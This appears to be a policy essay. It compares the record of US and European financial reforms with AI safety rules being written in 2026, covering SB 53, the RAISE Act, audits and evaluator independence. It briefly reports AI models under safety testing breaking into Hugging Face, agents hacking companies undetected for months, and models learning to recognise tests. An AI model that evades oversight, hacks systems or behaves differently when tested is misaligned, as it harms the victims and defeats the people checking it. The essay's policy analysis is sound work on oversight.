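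*Independents' day* (Clarke, Khorana and colleagues, 2011) compared the two kinds of analysts before and after the reforms. Haig reports that share price reactions to independent firms' recommendation changes became less informative. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior*, report that an earlier version of *Independents' day* found the settlement had no effect on the relative bias of earnings forecasts.

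Even if the SEC wanted objective advice for small investors rather than the best forecasts, the independent firms were not obviously more objective. Guan, Lu and Wong found that after the reforms, the independent firms' ratings were on average more flattering than those of the settling banks. John Coffee, a law professor who had testified on analysts' conflicts, warned in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some Investors Short* that independent firms might avoid offending the banks that bought their reports. Each bank's consultant had the final say over purchases, which guarded against this, but a firm that hoped for other work from a bank might still have avoided offending it.

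The same article quotes the finance professor Andrew Metrick, who saw little evidence that investors would pay enough to support many independent firms after the settlement money ran out. The five years of funding ended in 2009, and by 2012 the decline Metrick expected was in the news. The law firm Cooley summarized it that year in *Independent Analyst Research Fades*. Analysts whose pay had dropped had left the banks to start their own firms, and investors put off by the scandals had welcomed them for a while.

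Independent research survived, though. A survey that Haig uses was sent to 417 independent research firms in late 2014, and there may have been more. Most sell only to their own clients, and in July 2018 no more than ten of them appeared in either of two large databases of analysts' forecasts. Professional investors who can find and afford such research have plenty to choose from. The individual investors whom the settlement was supposed to help mostly lost access when the banks stopped paying for it.

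Another replacement is research that the covered company pays for, a business that IR Impact says grew after the settlement. It gives small companies some coverage, but an analyst paid by the company has a conflict of interest at least as direct as the one the settlement was meant to address.

### Cheaper trading and index funds

Brokerages' trading income, which had paid for some of their research, fell over the same years for reasons unrelated to the reforms. After US exchanges switched to decimal prices in 2000 and 2001, a dealer who resold 10,000 shares one price step above cost earned $100 instead of $625. The switch probably mattered most for heavily traded shares. The gap between buying and selling prices on a thinly traded share is usually many cents wide, so a smaller minimum step changes it less.

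The SEC's staff studied decimal prices in 2012 because critics blamed them for how few small companies were going public. According to Jim Hamilton's blog (2012), the staff thought decimal prices might be only one factor and noted that many studies covered only the months around the change to decimals. The staff also doubted whether a single price step suits small companies and wanted more research. A wider price step would raise dealers' profits on small shares at the expense of the investors who trade them, and the dealers could spend the money on something other than analysts.

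Index funds buy every company in an index in proportion to its size, so they do not need an analyst's opinion of any one of them. The American Securities Association (ASA), a lobby group for brokerages, told the SEC in a letter that index investing may play a role in the loss of coverage, along with regulation and European rules on paying for research. ASA mentions index investing even though it is asking for lighter regulation, which would not remove that cause. Some fund managers also replaced analysts with computer models, which can rate thousands of companies at little extra cost. Haig thinks the growth of cheap, rule-based funds has cut what brokerages earn from research.

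In 2022 the SEC's staff reported on investment research on small companies. Cook, who heads the brokerage regulator FINRA, says the study confirmed that coverage was shrinking, particularly for smaller companies. Cook attributes the trend to "a variety of factors", while Uyeda stresses the settlement. Each has a stake in the answer, since FINRA's research rules still bind every brokerage and Uyeda was defending the decision to end the settlement. The timing supports Cook's view, because a settlement that took effect in late 2003 cannot explain cuts that began around 2000.

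### Europe's separate bill for research

The European Union targeted the other source of money for research, trading commissions. Regulators there and in Britain thought that free research gave fund managers an improper reason to trade with a particular broker, according to *Investment Research, Revisited*, a 2024 speech by the SEC's Uyeda. Since January 2018, a law called MiFID II has required managers to agree on a price for research before they use it. They could charge it to their clients under a budget fixed in advance or pay it themselves. In late 2017, almost all British managers decided to pay it themselves, so research that had cost them nothing began to reduce their profits.

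Haig examined companies in Britain's FTSE All-Share index, along with American and continental European markets, using data to about the middle of 2018, and found that coverage was still "wide and deep". If coverage had depended on free research, many companies should have lost their analysts. Haig also found that the research that had disappeared was mostly surplus and that analysts were as optimistic as before.

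This reassuring result covers only the first few months. Brokerages may have kept unprofitable analysts for a while to see what clients would pay, and the FTSE All-Share leaves out the smallest companies, which were the most likely to suffer. The number of sell-side analysts had also fallen 10 percent between 2012 and 2016, before the law took effect, although share prices were rising. Brokerages may have been preparing for the strict rules that European regulators proposed in 2014, but the fall shows that analysts can lose their jobs during a boom even without a scandal or settlement.

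In 2021 the EU relaxed its rules and again let managers pay for trading and research together if the research covered companies worth less than €1 billion. In 2024 Britain and the EU decided to allow joint payment for research on companies of any size, subject to conditions. The EU's decision to start with small companies suggests that lawmakers were most worried about analyst coverage of those companies, but it does not show how much coverage they had lost.

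### What the newest figures show

The September 2003 figures in the table come from IR Impact's *Losing coverage* (2003), and the rest come from the SEC's small-business office. The office's 2022 figures appear in freewritings.law's *2022 Advocate for Small Business Capital Formation Report Presents Interesting Data* (2022), and its 2024 figures appear in Mondaq's *2024 OASB Report on IPO Activity and Small Public Companies*. The newest figures are in the SEC's *Staff Report* (2025), which the office published in January 2026 using an investment firm's data from June 2025.

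| Year | Companies | Average number of analysts | Companies with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 100 largest | 23 | not given |
| 2003 | All public companies | 2 | more than half |
| 2022 | Large | 9 | not given |
| 2022 | Small | 2 | not given |
| 2024 | Large | not given | 3% |
| 2024 | Small and mid-sized | not given | 44% |
| 2025 | S&P 500 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 2025 | Russell Microcap index | 3 | 17.3% |

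Officials quote the 44 percent figure, as Uyeda (2026) did in April in *Remarks To The Small Business Capital Formation Advisory Committee*. It is hard to reconcile with the 17.3 percent for the Russell Microcap index, whose median company is worth only $261 million. The index includes only the 2,000 or so smallest companies that qualify for it, so it probably omits many tiny ones that no analyst has ever followed. The share of companies without an analyst therefore depends heavily on which companies are counted.

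The table shows no decline in analysts per company. The average company had two in 2003, and even very small ones have about that many now. But thousands of small companies have left the stock market, and those that remain are much larger. The SEC's staff report cites research in which the average listed company was worth $2.05 billion in 1996 and $11.35 billion in 2023, after inflation. A few giants account for much of that growth, but a market of larger companies should still have more analysts per company. The lack of a clear increase is therefore consistent with thinner coverage of companies of any given size.

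It is not possible to say what percentage of the decline the reforms caused. The settlement can explain little of the 25 percent fall between 1999 and mid-2003, unless banks were cutting research in anticipation of it. Regulation FD was in force for most of that period and could explain more, but the evidence for its effect concerns companies worth around $71 million and comes from a period that overlaps with the crash. After 2003, the settlement removed some of the best analysts from twelve banks and made it harder for those banks to justify covering small companies. But brokerages outside the settlement also faced shrinking commissions, and would have faced them even if regulators had never sued anyone.

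## What this suggests for AI rules written after an incident

The financial reforms followed scandals or years of complaints, and American lawmakers are now writing AI rules in a similar mood. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing safety tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. More break-ins came to light, and on 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to speed up two new audit laws and study stricter ones. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. Nobody has yet measured what the AI laws achieve, so any lesson for them from the financial evidence is an inference.

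### The rules so far

The California law SB 53 is the nearest AI counterpart to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's reporting duties. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained an AI model with more than 10^26 calculations, and places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

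| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for some whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar frameworks and reports, plus a new state office that can write rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, audits from 1 January 2028 | Outside audits of large developers, with published summaries |
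| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026, criteria for auditors due by 1 May 2027 | Voluntary audits by organizations the state approves |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026, registry from 2029 | Auditors must register, but developers need not hire one |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025 | Documentation and, for the most powerful models, risk assessments and incident reports |
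| Federal override of state laws | Draft bill of June 2026, not law | A three-year block on state AI laws |

The New York date comes from a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois details come from MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and the status of the two California audit laws comes from Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, the European Commission could start enforcing the duties on general-purpose models in August 2026.

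Two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, wrote the draft federal override of state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In mid-November, Newsom was still complaining that Washington had no AI rules, and Moses considered SB 53 the only California AI safety law already having an effect. A Justice Department task force is also targeting California's AI laws.

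More rules may follow soon. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on 18 November, set out recommendations from state agencies and four outside experts. They want the state to set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

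### When computing power stands in for danger

A size limit works only if size tracks what lawmakers worry about. The SEC borrowed its $75 million line from its filing deadlines, and some companies kept themselves small to stay below it. Similarly, President Biden's 2023 executive order used a limit of 10^26 calculations to decide which AI developers had to report to the government, and California and New York later wrote that limit into their laws.

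In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. He credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do, and said outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing Anthropic used.

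This probably does not free Anthropic from the state laws. A developer counts as a frontier developer once it has trained one model above the limit, and "most" implies that some Claude models exceed it. California also counts the computing used to adjust a model after its first training run, which Kaplan's figures may not include. But some duties apply to individual models rather than the company, such as publishing a transparency report with each new frontier model. These duties do not apply to a model below the limit, however capable it is. Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway, but another developer might not.

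The limit will probably cover less each year. Suppose developers need only a third as much computing each year to reach the same ability. A model that needs 10^26 calculations in 2026 would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028, a ninth of the limit, and many more companies could afford to build it.

Nobody has shown that a developer kept a model small to escape a rule, and Kaplan's account suggests the motive was efficiency. Avoidance would be hard to detect, though, because only the developer knows how much computing it used. Researchers caught companies holding down their public float because share prices and accounts are public. A regulator looking for avoidance would need figures for models just below the limit as well as above it.

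Rules that apply only when a company releases a model can also miss harm that happens before release. New York's law covers developers that make their models available in the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". SB 53 does cover models that developers use only internally, through the risk summaries that developers send to the state.

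Definitions of an incident can fail in the same way. As passed in 2025, SB 53 counted losing control of a model as a critical incident only if someone died or was hurt, so a break-in that injured nobody might not qualify. In his order, Newsom asked for a definition that covers the recent incidents, which suggests that the existing one did not clearly cover them.

### Companies reporting on themselves

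Fewer than a third of the companies whose weak controls led to wrong accounts had reported a weakness while the accounts were wrong. AI developers also write their own safety reports. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of one of these reports.

Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which its models pursue goals it did not intend, was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of their safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

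One report from one company cannot show how often such reports mislead. Anthropic also let METR see the withheld material, which a company with more to hide might refuse to do. But someone who read all 186 pages of the public version would still have thought the monitoring was better than it was. METR was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk, so an outside review can be more honest than a company's report and still be unreliable.

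Reviews can improve a report before anyone relies on it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of models that automate AI research, then issued an updated review and expected the company to revise its public report along the same lines. Auditors have a similar effect when they prompt a company to repair its controls before the year ends, but counts of reported problems don't capture that benefit.

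An easy safeguard is for reviewers to state whether the redactions matter. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR wrote that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Legislators could require such a statement from every reviewer without forcing companies to publish their secrets.

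Employees may also know what a report leaves out. They exposed more large corporate frauds than auditors did, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's ban on retaliation rarely helped those who complained in its first years. SB 53's protections may also be weak. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for them. The law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, though an engineer on another team may be the first to notice a problem. Newsom's advisers recommended protecting contractors and former employees as well.

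Rewards brought many more employees forward in cases of health-care fraud, but they would not work well under SB 53 as it stands, because the law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If California paid whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of a penalty, as the SEC does, they could earn at most $300,000 per violation. That is probably less than a senior AI researcher would risk losing by speaking up.

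### Evaluators who want to be invited back

Financial auditors depend on their clients for fees, while AI evaluators usually depend on developers for both fees and access to the models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies share unreleased models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that evaluators were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind California's two auditor laws, has heard the same from other evaluators. In Lost Coast Outpost's *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All* (2026), she asked what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts.

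Evaluators are also short of time and money. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Several testers may share one connection to the model, with limits on how much each can use it. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds tests for AI models, said a harder version of one hacking test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

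The first compulsory AI audits may go badly. An experienced accounting profession had only five months to prepare for the first audits under section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and those audits cost far more than companies had expected. AI evaluators have longer to prepare, because Illinois's audits begin in January 2028, but they are still building their profession.

In August 2026, Fortune (2026) published an argument that a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would create a market for independent verification, modeled on financial audits, and move some safety expertise out of the AI companies. But AI evaluators would probably depend more on each client than accounting firms do, because there are thousands of public companies and only a few AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue. An accounting firm with 100 public clients loses one percent of them when one leaves,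 while an AI evaluator with four clients loses a quarter.

Newsom's advisers proposed that the state license evaluators and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or expertise. They also suggested that state officials might choose which evaluator examines each company. The financial evidence supports the first idea better, since audits improved where the PCAOB inspected the auditors. The nearest precedent for the second is the independent research that consultants picked for customers of the settling banks, which was neither more accurate nor clearly less biased than the banks' own research. Assigning evaluators would still remove their fear of not being invited back, a problem they have described, so the idea deserves a trial.

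The Senate Banking Committee's principle that auditors should not check their own work also applies to AI evaluation. An evaluator that designs a developer's safety tests should not later certify the results. But there are so few qualified evaluators that a strict ban could leave some developers with nobody to hire.

### Saying less, or saying it in private

After Regulation FD, small companies and technology companies told investors less, although the average company did not. Managers also continued to meet favored investors in private. AI rules could likewise lead companies to say less. SB 53 penalizes a developer that breaks its own published framework, which gives its lawyers good reason to prefer few commitments and vague language. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices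 California faces in carrying out the law.

Frank reports can also create legal risk. The SEC was more likely to penalize companies that had admitted to weak controls before correcting their accounts than companies that had not. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for attacks by its agents. The suit may be justified, but other developers will probably think of it when deciding how much to record about their own near misses.

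The voluntary audits under SB 813 have a related problem. According to Moses, an audit is relevant to a company's liability in court but does not settle it. A good result helps the company, and a bad one might help whoever is suing it. Companies that expect to pass therefore have more reason to volunteer, which would make the audited companies look safer than the industry as a whole.

SB 53 partly addresses this by letting developers send their summaries of internal risks to the state confidentially. Developers can be more candid in these summaries than in public, but outsiders cannot check them. The state could publish totals, such as the number of incidents of each type, without naming companies. With so few developers, readers might still guess which company was involved.

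The proposal to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours involves a similar trade-off. After two days a company often will not know what happened, so it may write a vague report to be safe. Requiring a brief notice within 48 hours and a full account a few weeks later would warn officials without punishing companies for early mistakes.

None of this is a strong argument against disclosure, because the warnings about Regulation FD were mostly wrong for larger companies. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. It comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors light regulation.

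### Small companies' costs and the pressure to repeal

In 2004, the smallest public companies that had the section 404(b) audit paid their auditors $1.14 for every $100 of revenue, about nine times the rate the largest companies paid. That imbalance helped critics win repeated exemptions. The state AI laws mostly avoid this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. An AI audit would have to cost a company at that limit $5.7 million a year to take the same share of its revenue. No company has yet had an audit under these laws, so the cost is unknown.

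New York's lighter duties, including a transparency report for each new model, apply to frontier developers of any size. But training a model with 10^26 calculations takes a great deal of money, and the law leaves out companies that only use or adapt other developers' models, so few small companies will probably have to comply. If legislators lowered the computing limit to catch efficient models, they would bring in smaller companies and recreate the problem that the revenue limit now avoids.

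Legislators can weaken a law even without complaints from small companies. New York softened the RAISE Act before it took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also delayed enforcement until January 2027. For a company at the revenue limit, the new maximum for a first violation equals 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

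In John Coffee's theory, lobbyists weaken reforms after the crisis fades, but New York amended its rules in March 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. The amendment also matched New York's definitions to California's, so developers don't have to follow two versions of the same rule. As with the section 404 exemptions, it is hard to say how much of this was lobbying and how much was sensible correction.

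A federal override would remove state AI rules much faster than Congress and the SEC weakened the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They exempted companies from the section 404(b) audit one group at a time over more than 20 years, while one act of Congress could suspend every state AI law at once. Developers would have a fair complaint about inconsistent state rules, but they could use it against good rules as well as bad ones.

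Newsom's advisers suggest a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a public computing service meant to widen access to AI. Public companies also pay fees to support the PCAOB, but that money goes to overseeing auditors. A surcharge for an unrelated purpose would make audits more expensive and be easy for opponents to criticize.

### Where the comparison with finance fails

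Accounting rules define correct accounts, and a restatement shows when the auditor missed something. AI safety has no agreed equivalent. Evaluators can test whether a model will help with a hacking attack, but they disagree about how well the result predicts the model's behavior in ordinary use. Models are also getting better at recognizing tests, according to Chan. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that "there is a crisis in benchmarking", because models score so highly on the standard tests that the results no longer distinguish them.

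Illinois avoids this problem by requiring audits of compliance. An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised in its framework, much as a financial auditor checks whether accounts follow the rules. But a developer with a weak framework can pass. Lehman Brothers received clean opinions on its accounts and controls before it failed, and an AI company could likewise pass every audit and then have a serious accident.

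The people at risk are also different. Bad accounts mainly hurt investors, who can demand a lower share price, sell, or vote. Hugging Face had no vote at OpenAI, and neither would the victims of a biological attack. AI rules could lower a developer's share price and still be worth having, so studies that judge the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by share prices are a poor guide to them. Roberta Romano's proposal to let shareholders opt out of such rules makes little sense when most of the harm falls on others.

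Harm to outsiders also makes the calculation very uncertain. Suppose audits of the whole industry cost $50 million a year and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The audits would pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. Researchers have rough estimates of how often corporate fraud happens and what it costs, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to estimate from. The same calculation can therefore justify almost any rule, or none, depending on the figures someone chooses.

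Because there are few developers, a regulator can talk to every one of them, and an evaluator could work full time inside each, as Newsom's order asked his agencies to consider. But researchers could not repeat the threshold comparisons that produced the best evidence on section 404, because those needed hundreds of companies on either side of the threshold.

AI also changes much faster than accounting. The PCAOB took three years to replace its first standard for auditing internal controls, and the controls changed little in that time. AI developers will release several generations of models over three years. A test that was demanding when an agency adopted it may be useless by the time anyone studies whether it worked.

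### The case for acting quickly

California is acting quickly on ideas that are older than the incidents. Newsom's order gave the agencies about eight weeks to report, and the first new bills can come when the legislature returns on 7 December. Critics of crisis lawmaking would probably object to that timetable. But in 2024 SB 1047 would already have required safety plans before training, the ability to shut a model down, and outside audits, according to a California Assembly staff analysis. Newsom vetoed the bill, and *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that his order revived parts of it.

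The ban on auditors' consulting also came only after a crisis. Public opinion alone had not been enough in California, where about three in four people said in spring 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, that the government should require tests of advanced models.

Supporters of the new proposals want action at once. The auditing nonprofit AVERI urges Newsom to call a special session or use powers he already has, in praise gathered by the governor's office and reprinted in Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Auditors have an interest in compulsory audits, as the accounting firms did in 2004. But waiting does delay new rules, because, according to Moses, California laws usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote for an earlier start.

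The better argument for speed is that waiting may allow harm that can't be corrected later. Ziosi and others describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too soon may lock in rules that don't work, and waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. The Assembly analysis quotes a similar warning that a sudden leap in AI's abilities could make it impossible to reduce the harm. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's mistakes cost companies money, and regulators later corrected some of them, but a catastrophe that a rule would have prevented might be irreversible. That favors some early action even on thin evidence, although it does not justify every measure proposed in an emergency.

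The financial reforms are a rough guide to which AI rules can be written quickly. Congress created the PCAOB within weeks of WorldCom's disclosure, and its inspections have the best record of anything in the Act, but the first section 404(b) audits were rushed and expensive. Lawmakers could quickly require incident reports, protect whistleblowers, create an oversight body and make developers prove that they can shut a model down. They could begin with short trial audits and give evaluators more time to work out detailed standards for full ones.

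### Rules that officials can test and correct

Staggered start dates gave researchers some of their best evidence on PCAOB inspections. The state AI laws also start at different times, but they cover mostly the same companies, which do not build a separate model for each state. Staggering the audits themselves would be better. A state with eight large developers could choose four by lot to audit in the first year.

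Even then the evidence would be limited. If the audits did nothing, the four audited companies would have the four best safety records by luck in one draw out of 70, and any result much weaker than that would prove little. Officials could learn more by choosing at random within companies. If each of the eight developers makes ten important safety claims and an auditor closely examines a random five, officials can compare 80 claims instead of eight companies. Developers would not know in advance which claims the auditor would check, which also guards against the kind of preparation that followed the KPMG leak.

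Regulators need baseline data before a new rule takes effect. The SEC had no such data on leaks before Regulation FD. SB 53's incident reports give California a start, but the number of reported incidents will jump if the state widens its definition of an incident, just as restatements rose when auditors began to look harder. Officials could ask developers to report under both the old and new definitions for two years. They could also require a search of the previous year's records before the stricter rule begins, since some of the 2026 hacks went unnoticed for months.

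Lawmakers should leave technical limits and test methods to an agency that can change them, as Congress did with auditing standards. The 10^26 limit is in the text of the state laws. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. New York's new office can write its own rules, though it may not be able to change definitions set in the law. According to a California Assembly analysis, one version of the state's auditor legislation would have gone further by creating a commission to publish minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety, and to suspend auditors.

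Delegation has its own risks. The SEC refused to use some of its power to grant exceptions, and it has since removed or replaced leaders of the PCAOB. An AI agency would need staff who understand the models, but the companies it regulates can pay them far more.

Scheduled reviews would give lawmakers a reason to return to the subject after news coverage fades, but would not oblige them to act on the findings. Congress added exemptions from the section 404(b) audit a year after the SEC's staff had advised keeping the requirement. A law can at least set the review date, the questions to be answered and the data companies must supply, so that reviewers do not have to rely on surveys of executives.

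It may be best to review an AI law's technical standards every year and the law as a whole after about three. A review of section 404 after one year would have judged it when it was most expensive, while five years is a very long time in AI. Ziosi and others write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They see the law partly as a way to produce evidence for later rules, so the first review could check whether officials have learned anything new from its reports.
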